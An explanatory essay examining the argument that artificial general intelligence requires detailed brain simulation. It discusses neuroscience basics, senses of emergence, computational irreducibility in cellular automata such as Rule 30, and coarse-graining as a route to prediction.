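# Does reproducing intelligence require high-fidelity simulation of emergent behaviour?

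## Brains, simulations and the argument in outline

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Some scientists and philosophers argue that such a machine is far off or out of reach. They think intelligence emerges from brain dynamics so complex that only a very detailed simulation could reproduce them. Their argument draws on neuroscience, complex systems theory and machine learning, and following it requires a few terms from each.

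### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It collects input from other neurons, and when that input pushes the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that runs down its output fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and at most of these the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience, which is a large part of how a brain learns. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, act more slowly. They spread through the tissue and alter how whole groups of neurons respond to the same input, so the same wiring can behave in several ways.

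The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues in the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average from those four brains. A later count of five elderly women's brains, using the same technique, averaged 67 billion. Lent (2025), who had taken part in the original count, defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. Synapse numbers are less certain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) gives 180 to 320 trillion, or about 2,000 to 4,000 per neuron. This uncertainty matters little to the argument, because the neuron estimates differ by less than a factor of two, and the amount of detail modelled inside each neuron changes the computation a simulation needs by far more than that.

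### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network keeps the idea of many simple connected units and drops nearly everything else. Each unit takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

One common φ sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The nonlinearity is essential because without it, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

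The weights start random, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. Engineers choose a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an example, and a computer calculates how L would change if each weight moved slightly. The computer then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Most of training is repeating this over an enormous number of examples.

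Large language models first learn to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. To produce text, the system picks a token according to the network's probabilities, appends it and runs again. After this first stage of training, developers train the model further, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems.

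This procedure uses no measurements of neurons, although brains did produce the text. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) rates brain models on several scales of biological realism. Typical artificial networks rank lowest on the scales for cell types and timing, because they have one kind of unit and no representation of time. If intelligence requires a faithful simulation of a brain, networks like these will not reproduce it.

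### Simulation, emulation and fidelity

In 2008 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for whole brain emulation, the project of scanning a particular brain and running a software model of it. They distinguished simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from emulation, which mimics the internal causes of those results at some suitable level of description.

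A footnote in the roadmap defines simulation and emulation more strictly. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it receives the same inputs and starts from nearly the same state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. Without this condition, the outputs could match only because of how G is defined.

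Zanichelli and colleagues adopt this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary, which they class as a simulation. The model can pick up the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain, so many different brains are compatible with the same text.

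Most of science uses "simulation" differently, to mean a computer model that steps a system forward in time from rules for its parts, and this report follows that usage from here on. A weather model that advances the air in each grid cell minute by minute is a simulation. So is a brain emulation, which must also match the brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causes at a chosen level of detail. The diary model is not a simulation in this sense, because it has no parts that correspond to neurons. It is a learned surrogate, a model trained on data to predict a system's behaviour without simulating its parts. The distinction matters because the claim that intelligence "only needs a simulation" means that matching outputs is enough under the 2008 usage, but calls for a model of the brain's parts under the ordinary one.

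Fidelity is how much of the original's detail a simulation includes, and how accurately. A simulation can be detailed but inaccurate, for example if a modeller puts ion channels into every cell but gets their values wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise define a "minimal brain emulation" by the features it must contain, and treat its match with biological measurements as a separate question.

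More detail is not always better, either. According to the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, software that emulates an old computer reproduces the processor and memory but ignores the electronics inside the components, because only the stored bits and their processing affect the result. For brains, the roadmap lists eleven possible levels of detail, from high-level information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. A large part of the dispute is about which level is right for reproducing intelligence.

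### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument in its full form runs as follows.

1. **Emergence.** Intelligence is emergent: it is a property of the brain as a system of many parts, and no single part has it.
2. **No-shortcut.** The only way to get emergent behaviour is to run the underlying parts, step by step.
3. **Fidelity.** The run must be very accurate and detailed.
4. **Copying.** A machine can be intelligent only by reproducing the brain's dynamics.

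**Conclusion.** An intelligent machine requires a very accurate and detailed simulation of a brain.

Emergence must be weak here, meaning that the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and their rules. If it were strong, that behaviour would not follow from them even in principle, and even a perfect simulation of the parts might not produce intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the four premises together, but not from any three of them. If the copying premise is false, the other three describe what it would take to reproduce a brain, but do not apply to a machine that becomes intelligent by some other route. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) raises a narrower doubt, noting that the brain handles more than intelligence and that it is unclear how many of its processes a model of intelligence would need.

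Suppose instead that the fidelity premise is false. Someone would still have to run the parts, but crude versions of them might be enough. A system that has to be run is not necessarily hard to run. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. The rule is very simple, and although one still has to run the program to see what it will do, an ordinary computer can run it without trouble.

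If no-shortcut fails, a handful of summary variables might be enough to predict the behaviour that matters. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap gives the example of a laser, where an accurate model of how the light grows and decays can leave out the individual atoms. Emergence, which sounds like the least controversial of the four, is needed to connect intelligence with no-shortcut, because no-shortcut covers only emergent behaviour. If one separable component with a simple description produced intelligence, an engineer could build that component from its description and ignore the rest of the brain.

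The argument needs all four premises, so it can be no more certain than the least certain of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all four together only about a 41% chance. The premises are probably not independent, though. Someone who thinks that tiny events in single neurons regularly change what a person does will lean towards both the no-shortcut and fidelity premises, which raises the joint probability. A critic needs to refute only one premise to defeat the argument, but that would not show that the conclusion is false or that AGI is easy.

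### Impossible, too expensive, or unknown

Even if all four premises are true, they establish only what AGI would require, not whether anyone can meet that requirement. People who accept the argument draw three different conclusions on that question.

The strongest conclusion is that AGI is impossible. The best-known defence of this position is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), in which Landgrebe and Smith argue that the obstacle is mathematical and permanent. A more modest conclusion is that AGI is out of reach for now, because the simulation would need more computing power than anyone has. The third is that nobody could specify the simulation, even with unlimited computing power, because nobody knows which details to include.

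Sandberg and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute roadmap lists computability and simulation tractability as separate assumptions. Computability means that a computer could in principle calculate whatever brain activity affects behaviour. Anyone who wants to show that AGI is impossible has to attack an assumption of this kind. Simulation tractability means that a computer people could realistically build can run the model at its lowest level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that brain activity could be computable even if simulating it were hopelessly slow. A shortage of computing power is therefore a reason to think that simulation is impractical, but not that AGI is impossible. The shortage also shrinks as hardware improves.

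A separate problem is that researchers don't yet know which biological details a brain emulation must include. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this as a central, unresolved question. They list gap junctions (direct electrical connections between neurons), specific proteins, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators among the features whose functional importance remains poorly understood. A feature that nobody has yet modelled may prove essential or unnecessary, so this uncertainty is not evidence that every detail matters. They propose to answer the question experimentally in animals with small nervous systems, such as worms, flies and young zebrafish, where researchers can collect enough data to test a model with and without a given feature.

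### What counts as artificial general intelligence

This report defines AGI by performance, as a machine that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The definition doesn't require physical skill or consciousness. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a measurable version of much the same idea, in which an AGI must have at least the breadth of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and be at least as good at each. The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, but got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain new information.

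Other definitions set different standards. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted by Caporal in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*). That standard is as much about the economy as about the mind, and Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly decline to measure it. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses a narrower test, the level of most human experts on most intellectual work at a computer, and judges that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. Some people doubt that the term can be saved, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) includes the objection that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. That may well be right, but it is an objection to the word "general" more than to the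 standard, since a machine could match people even if human cognition is not general.

The definition of AGI affects the argument in two places, the first being the premise that an AGI must copy the brain. If an AGI must have everything a human mind has, including feelings and will, this premise is nearly true by definition. If AGI is a level of performance, the premise is a factual claim about how that performance can arise, and the abilities of machines that don't copy a brain are evidence against it.

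The second is how to score the machines that already exist. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. If they are right in the sense of general intelligence that the argument uses, the argument has already failed, because GPT-6 Astra is not a simulation of a brain. A defender of the argument could still cite the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, which predate every model of 2026. GPT-5 lacked 43 points on those scores and, most importantly for the defender, got zero for long-term memory storage. The defender could say that only the brain's own dynamics could supply the missing points.

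## What emergence means

Few people would dispute that intelligence belongs to the whole brain, not to any single neuron. But "emergent" has several senses, and whether the rest of the argument follows depends on which one people mean.

The emergence premise as stated uses the broadest sense of emergence, in which a whole has a kind of property that its parts cannot have. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls this nominal emergence in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. For example, a cup of water is fluid and transparent, but a single water molecule can be neither. The physicist Ross McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, treats having such new properties as the defining feature of emergence. He adds that nobody has established whether other features associated with emergence, such as unpredictability and irreducibility, are necessary or sufficient for it.

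Nominal emergence covers too much. A circle has a shape and its points do not, yet anyone who knows that all the points lie the same distance from a centre can tell immediately that they form a circle. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002) points out in *Varieties of Emergence* that, by this standard, filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties. The no-shortcut premise is false of circles, so the argument needs a narrower sense of emergence.

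### Effective theories

The best-known argument for studying wholes in their own terms comes from the physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, including our minds and bodies, but denied that scientists could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct everything else.

Anderson's main example was symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip, which makes it electrically lopsided, although the laws that govern it favour neither direction. The lopsidedness evens out because the molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never does. Some crystals are so large that their lopsidedness would outlast the universe. Anderson called this broken symmetry,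 and it gives large systems lasting properties that small ones lack.

Knowing the laws was not enough to find such properties. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some materials, 30 years before they explained it. They also took decades to realise that an atomic nucleus can be shaped like a football or a plate. According to Anderson, that discovery needed no new laws but would have been extremely hard to derive from the existing ones. It took an inspired guess about how to describe the nucleus. People often apply his slogan to brains, but he allowed that there might be no useful parallel between the simplest cases in physics and the truly complex ones in biology.

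A description that works at the higher level is an effective theory, a set of rules that predicts a few summary variables without reference to the detail beneath them. Replacing the detail with those variables is called coarse-graining. Suppose the full state of a system is x, and one step of its rule turns x into f(x). A coarse-graining C turns x into a much shorter summary, C(x). An effective theory is a rule F for the summaries such that

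C(f(x)) ≈ F(C(x))

for the states the system actually visits. In words, running the parts and then summarising gives nearly the same answer as summarising first and then applying the simpler rule. Where this holds, two states with the same summary have nearly the same future, however much they differ in detail.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) hold that any claim of emergence requires at least a coarse-grained description that still predicts the system's behaviour. In their example, a molecular model of a fluid has to track the position and momentum of every particle, whereas fluid dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass. Engineers often still have to simulate a flow step by step, but they do so without modelling its molecules.

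Gas pressure is simpler still. In a box of length L, a molecule moving towards an end wall at speed v hits that wall once every 2L/v seconds and delivers momentum 2mv each time, where m is its mass. Adding up the N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure:

P = Nm⟨v²⟩/V

Here V is the volume of the box and ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed in that direction. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, but the formula describes them with only their number, their mass and one average.

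### Weak emergence and the Game of Life

Bedau wanted a sense of emergence that excluded such easy cases. In his earlier paper *Weak Emergence* (1997), he called a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the system's external conditions, such as its starting state, "but only by simulation". No derivation of such a state is shorter than simulating the parts step by step.

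His main illustration is Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on the grid has eight neighbours. A live cell stays alive if two or three of them are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Everything that happens on the grid follows from this rule and the starting pattern.

Some patterns, such as the glider, are easy to predict. A glider is a group of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. Anyone who has worked through those four steps can predict that after four million steps on an otherwise empty grid, the glider will be a million cells further along. The R pentomino also has only five live cells, but it is much harder to predict. It throws out debris and gliders and keeps changing until step 1,103, when it settles into a stable pattern that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Nobody knows how to work out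 that result without running the pattern.

The path of a lone glider is not weakly emergent, because a simple formula gives it. But whether a random starting pattern will soon produce a glider is generally weakly emergent. Bedau shows two random patterns, one in which a glider was emerging by step 26 and another that had produced none by step 115.

Whether a pattern is weakly emergent does not depend on the skill or equipment of the person deriving it. Bedau points out that even a calculator vastly faster than any human would still have to go through the steps. If someone later found a shortcut for deriving a pattern, that would show the pattern had never been weakly emergent. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls systems without such shortcuts computationally irreducible.

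Weak emergence is hard to establish because it requires that no shortcut exists, including any that nobody has thought of. Bedau concedes that he knows of no proof even for the R pentomino. His evidence is that people have looked at many such patterns without finding a shortcut, which is reasonable for a research programme but leaves the claim open to refutation. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* cites a further objection by Wilson (2013), that Bedau's definition can describe only the limits of what we know, and offers an interpretation meant to answer it.

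### Surprise

In everyday use, "emergent" often just means "surprising". Chalmers, unlike Bedau, defines weak emergence as a high-level phenomenon that is unexpected given the low-level principles. The two definitions can disagree. A glider counts for Chalmers because it is unexpected to someone who has seen only the rule, even though its path has a simple formula. In notes he wrote as a student in 1990, Chalmers accepted that this makes emergence partly psychological, because it depends on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce.

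In research on language models, an "emergent ability" is one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, often with the suggestion that it appeared suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues object that emergence in the scientific sense doesn't require an abrupt change. Surprise is also no measure of how much computation a system needs, because even a very surprising result can take one line to derive.

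### Strong emergence

Strong emergence is a far more radical idea. Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when the truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from the truths about the lower level. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad proposed something similar, that even someone with complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes could not deduce certain properties of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes the passage.

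Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence: consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be a given system. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains apparently still could not deduce what it is like to see red. He also argues that it seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. Both arguments rest on intuitions that many philosophers reject. Chalmers still expects that duplicating a person's brain state would duplicate their experience, but only because of an extra law of nature linking the two, which physics alone doesn't imply.

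He distinguishes emergent qualities, such as conscious experience, from emergent behaviour. If behaviour were strongly emergent, certain large-scale arrangements of matter would follow their own laws, and the ordinary low-level laws would give wrong predictions wherever those arrangements occurred. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor has used variants of the Game of Life to separate weak from strong emergence. Suppose, for example, that in a variant the cells forming a glider survived for an extra step, and that the rule for single cells and their neighbours didn't imply this. A simulation using only that rule would go wrong as soon as the first glider formed.

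Chalmers knows of no compelling evidence for strongly emergent behaviour, though he regards quantum measurement as the most likely place to find it. Bedau is harsher and calls strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". He also notes that its defenders kept citing the same papers from about 25 years earlier, which one would not expect of a successful scientific idea.

### Two senses that pull in opposite directions

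The table applies these senses to five standard cases.

| Case | Do a few summary variables suffice? | Is simulation the only derivation? | Is it underivable even in principle? | Is it surprising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pressure | Yes | No | No | Not to someone who pictures molecules hitting a wall |
| Glider | Yes, for a lone glider | No for its path; apparently yes for whether a random pattern makes one | No | Yes, given only the rule |
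| Flock of birds | Probably, for the movement of the flock | Probably, for each bird's exact path | No | Yes, to someone looking for a leader |
| Traffic jam | Yes, for whether one forms | Probably, for which cars stop and when | No | Sometimes |
| Consciousness | Nobody has an agreed set | Unknown | Yes, according to Chalmers | Yes |

Whether predicting a flock or a traffic jam requires simulation depends on what one wants to predict. Each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the flock steers around obstacles. Predicting where one particular bird will be in a minute probably requires simulating the whole flock, but predicting that the flock will go around a tree does not. Bedau makes the same point about a traffic jam during a transit strike. Each blocked car has its own history, but there would still have been a jam with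 different cars, because the strike pushed traffic density above a critical level.

Bedau gives a clearer example in a variant of the Game of Life called 2-2 Life, where a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly two of its neighbours are alive now. Almost any starting pattern that grows spreads across the grid as a churning, random-looking mass. Anyone who has watched a few runs can predict that the mass will keep spreading, although finding out which cells will be alive at step 1,000 requires running every step. Bedau counts even the spreading as weakly emergent, because people learned about it by observation and did not derive it from the rule. A weakly emergent property can therefore be predictable from experience.

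The argument about intelligence can go wrong here by confusing two senses of emergence. A behaviour is emergent in Bedau's sense if no derivation of it is shorter than a simulation, and in the effective-theory sense if most of the underlying detail can be dropped. The no-shortcut premise needs Bedau's sense, but many of the usual examples of emergence, such as fluids and traffic jams, illustrate the effective-theory sense at least as well. For example, the fact that water is wet although no molecule is wet does not show that a brain must be simulated neuron by neuron, because engineers routinely model water without tracking its molecules.

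### Whether intelligence is emergent in the sense required

To show that intelligence is weakly emergent, one would have to specify a property of the brain, choose a level of parts, such as neurons or molecules, and give reasons to think that no derivation from those parts is shorter than simulating them. The choice of property matters most. The exact words a person will say in ten minutes may well be weakly emergent, but her ability to do long division seems different, because it persists after a night's sleep or a cup of coffee, when the states of her neurons have changed in countless ways.

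Bedau draws a comparable distinction between two ways of producing a stream of six gliders. One is an irregular jumble of cells that happens to emit them, and the only explanation is the history of the individual cells. The other is a glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders at regular intervals. Many arrangements of cells are glider guns, and swapping one for another that fires the same kind of glider would produce the same stream. General ability seems more like the glider gun, because it persists through many changes of detail.

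A defender can reply that an intelligent machine has to run to produce answers, just as a glider gun has to run to fire. That is true, but the machine can run any process that gives good answers. Its answers don't have to match those of a particular brain, so the difficulty of predicting that brain is not by itself an obstacle.

Strong emergence gives the defender of the fidelity premise no better support. If intelligent behaviour were strongly emergent, it would depend on an extra law that even a perfect simulation of the brain's molecules would leave out. A programmer could add that law only after discovering it by studying whole brains. The defender, however, assumes that the parts already contain everything needed. If only consciousness is strongly emergent, that doesn't support the premise either, because an AGI need not be conscious.

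### Whether the word explains anything

In his essay *The Futility of Emergence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, complains that people say "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" as if that explained intelligence. He argues that someone who learns this can make no new predictions about how minds behave. He accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows, as in the claim that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics.

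*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that calling consciousness emergent is more informative than calling it a phenomenon, because "emergent" means that it arises from interactions among simpler things that lack it. That is correct, and it rules out some views, such as the idea that one special cell is conscious. But it doesn't specify which interactions matter or what they will produce.

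A stated coarse-graining, such as the claim that a jam forms when traffic density passes a critical value, does much better because it predicts an outcome from a named variable and could turn out to be wrong. If defenders of the argument offered something similar for intelligence, their first premise would begin to explain how brains produce it. They would also have identified the summary variables that matter, which would give engineers a reason to think they could leave out the rest.

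## Whether a complex system can be predicted without simulating its parts

According to the no-shortcut premise, the only way to get emergent behaviour is to run the underlying parts step by step. The mathematician John von Neumann came close to this idea in a 1948 talk on brains and computing machines, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He discussed McCulloch and Pitts's proof that a network of idealised neurons can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. He then asked whether anyone could describe everything a brain does in that way.

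Von Neumann's example was recognising triangles. A description of this ability can start with ordinary triangles, but it must also cover those with curved sides, those with gaps in their sides and those suggested only by shading. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of the general ability to see that two things look alike. Von Neumann thought the wiring of the visual brain might itself be "the simplest logical expression or definition" of that general ability.

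Von Neumann suggested that the pattern of connections between neurons might have no simpler description, but he still believed that understanding the nervous system would take a new logical theory. His remark also concerns the length of a description, which is different from the amount of computation. The rule of the Game of Life fits in two sentences, but its consequences can take a very long time to work out. A telephone directory can't be shortened much, but anyone can look up a number in it quickly. Von Neumann treated each neuron as a black box that fires when it receives enough input, so his suggestion doesn't support the idea that a model must include the chemistry inside the cells.

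### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less computation than running the process. "Much less" is vague, and Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) that it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine.

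The standard test cases are elementary cellular automata, which are simpler than the Game of Life. Each consists of a row of black and white cells. At every step, a cell's new colour depends only on the current colours of the cell and its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. If black is 1 and white is 0, the new value is the sum of the neighbours' values modulo 2, meaning the remainder after division by 2. Adding neighbours is also how one builds Pascal's triangle. Starting from a single black cell at position 0, the cell at position x after t steps therefore has the value

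C(t, (t + x)/2) mod 2

for positions between −t and t where t + x is even. All other cells are white. Here C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from n.

The binomial coefficient C(n, k) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has one, so we can tell whether it is odd without calculating it. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 40 is 0000101000, so C(1000, 40) is odd and the cell 920 places to the left of the centre is black at step 1,000. The number 41 also has a 1 in the last place, where 1,000 has a 0, so C(1000, 41) is even and the cell 918 places to the left is white. Each result takes a comparison of ten binary digits instead of a simulation of about a million cells.

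The shortcut also works for other starting rows. In Rule 90, 2ᵏ steps can be computed in one jump by setting each cell to the sum, modulo 2, of the cells 2ᵏ places to its left and right. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps give the same row as 1,000 steps.

### Rule 30

Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. With p, q and r for the left, centre and right cells, the new value is

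(p + q + r + qr) mod 2

Because of the product qr, the contributions of separate cells don't simply add up, so the shortcuts that work for Rule 90 fail for Rule 30. Without that term, the rule would be Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory and similar shortcuts. From a single black cell, the centre column of Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and looks random from then on.

Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n operations. The third is a test of irreducibility. Running the rule directly takes on the order of n² operations, because each step updates a whole row. Even if the answer to the third question is yes, a method that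 needs far fewer operations might still exist, since n² is a billion times larger than n for the billionth cell.

The numerical evidence fits Wolfram's expectations. The column does not settle into a repeating pattern in its first billion steps, which contain 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. He also ran many statistical tests and found no significant departure from randomness, and his attempts to train a neural network to predict the column failed.

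Mathematicians have proved much less. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns of the Rule 30 pattern can both become periodic, which leaves open whether one column can. Condrey (2026) argues in a preprint, *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, that no column can settle permanently on one colour if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells. Whether a column can eventually alternate between the two colours is still an open question.

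The shortcut for Rule 90 works by reading binary digits. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a similar shortcut for Rule 30 can't be simple. A machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the digits of n, starting with the last, and outputs the colour of Rule 30's nth centre cell would need at least 8,191 states. This doesn't rule out a complicated machine or a different type of shortcut.

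Random starting rows are easier to analyse. If every cell starts black or white with equal probability, each cell remains equally likely to be black or white at every later step, because the left neighbour acts as a coin toss that determines whether Rule 30 flips the result from the other two cells. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves this but cautions that the proof does not cover the column that grows from a single black cell.

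"Irreducible" can't mean that no saving is possible, because small savings exist for any one-dimensional cellular automaton. In *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, Natal and Al-saadi (2024) compute a table of what a rule does to every possible short stretch of cells over several steps, then use it to skip those steps. This cuts the time from the order of n² to n²/log n, but the tables soon become enormous. They estimate that, on an ordinary processor, a program using a table that covers 27 steps of Rule 30 would need 4.5 petabytes for the table and would overtake the best conventional program after about 60 years.

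Rule 30 is the best-known example of a process thought to be irreducible. Wolfram strongly suspects that it is, but he acknowledges that proving it would be very hard. Almost all the lower limits that mathematicians have proved on the difficulty of particular computations are weak, and many show little more than that a program needs time to read its input. The evidence that Rule 30 is irreducible, as with the R pentomino, is that people have looked for a shortcut and not found one.

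Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. As Wolfram notes, this doesn't establish what happens from a particular row or how long a particular result takes to find. So universality doesn't prove the claim in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that finding a cell in a later row requires simulating every step in order. The paper also cites proofs that predicting many automata is P-complete. On a widely believed but unproven assumption, this means that adding processors can't dramatically speed up every such prediction. That is a good reason to expect hard cases, but it doesn't make every question about such an automaton hard.

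### Predicting the large scale

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a different kind of shortcut, a rule that predicts a summary of the cells without predicting every cell. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with one new cell, whose colour depended on the block's contents. A summary succeeded only if it met the condition for an effective theory exactly, with one step of the new rule corresponding to N steps of the original.

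Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all 65,534 ways to label blocks of four cells black or white without giving every block the same label. They also searched for summaries with more than two colours. Across both searches, they found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, all except Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions.

Rule 146, one of the successes, produces an irregular, seemingly random pattern. Suppose one divides the row into blocks of three cells and marks a block black only if all three cells are black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if both of its neighbours are black, and each step of Rule 128 corresponds to three steps of Rule 146. Every black region loses one block from each end at each step of Rule 128. A region of exactly 100 black blocks will therefore have none left after 50 of these steps,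 or 150 steps of Rule 146. One can predict this without computing the irregular pattern around the region.

The fine detail is still unpredictable. When Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a few cells in the starting row of Rule 146, the difference kept spreading through the pattern. But the change left the starting summary unchanged, so the summary was also unchanged at every later step. In an earlier letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they concluded that a physical system can be irreducible in detail and still predictable at a coarse level, which is usually the level people care about.

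Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in one lane. A black cell is a car, and it moves one cell to the right whenever that cell is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives 0, 1 or 2, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. These counts follow a rule of their own, so one can track where the jams are without tracking individual cars.

But the figure of 240 makes shortcuts seem more common than they are. For Rule 110, one coarse-graining merges only two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells, so it keeps almost all the detail. Another marks only a single five-cell pattern. Because that pattern can never appear after the start, the summary is blank from the first step onwards and predicts only that the pattern will stay absent. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call this trivial. They found a better example in a universal automaton with 14 colours, where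 a summary tracks three kinds of structure that persist unchanged and ignores everything else. But the published rule for that automaton had gaps, and they chose how to fill them.

Testing larger blocks has helped little. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a more efficient search to test every pair of elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells. At a millisecond per candidate, the original method would have taken about 10²⁸ years for blocks of seven. They found 56 new reductions, many of them to rules that turn every cell the same colour, but still found none for the same 16 rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld had suspected that the failures were due to limited computing power, and they conjectured that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale. Nobody has proved this conjecture, which counts even a summary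 that is always blank as a successful coarse-graining.

### When a summary is self-contained

Researchers have tried to define mathematically when a higher-level description of a system is enough without the lower-level details. In *Quantifying Causal Emergence Shows That Macro Can Beat Micro* (2013), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues used a measure called effective information. It is the number of bits of information a system's next state gives about its starting state when the system is started in each possible state equally often. Hoel calls it causal emergence when a higher-level description has more effective information than the full description.

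In one example, a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it always stays put. Its effective information is 0.54 bits, because the next state usually reveals little about which of the seven came before. Grouping the seven into a single state leaves two states that each always lead to themselves, and raises the effective information to 1 bit.

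This gain comes from how the measure divides trials among the states. The eighth state gets one trial in eight in the detailed description but one in two in the summary. If it gets half the trials in both, the detailed description also scores exactly 1 bit. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst questioned whether the measure captures either causation or emergence. A high score can still help a scientist choose a useful description, but it doesn't show that the summary contains anything missing from the detailed description.

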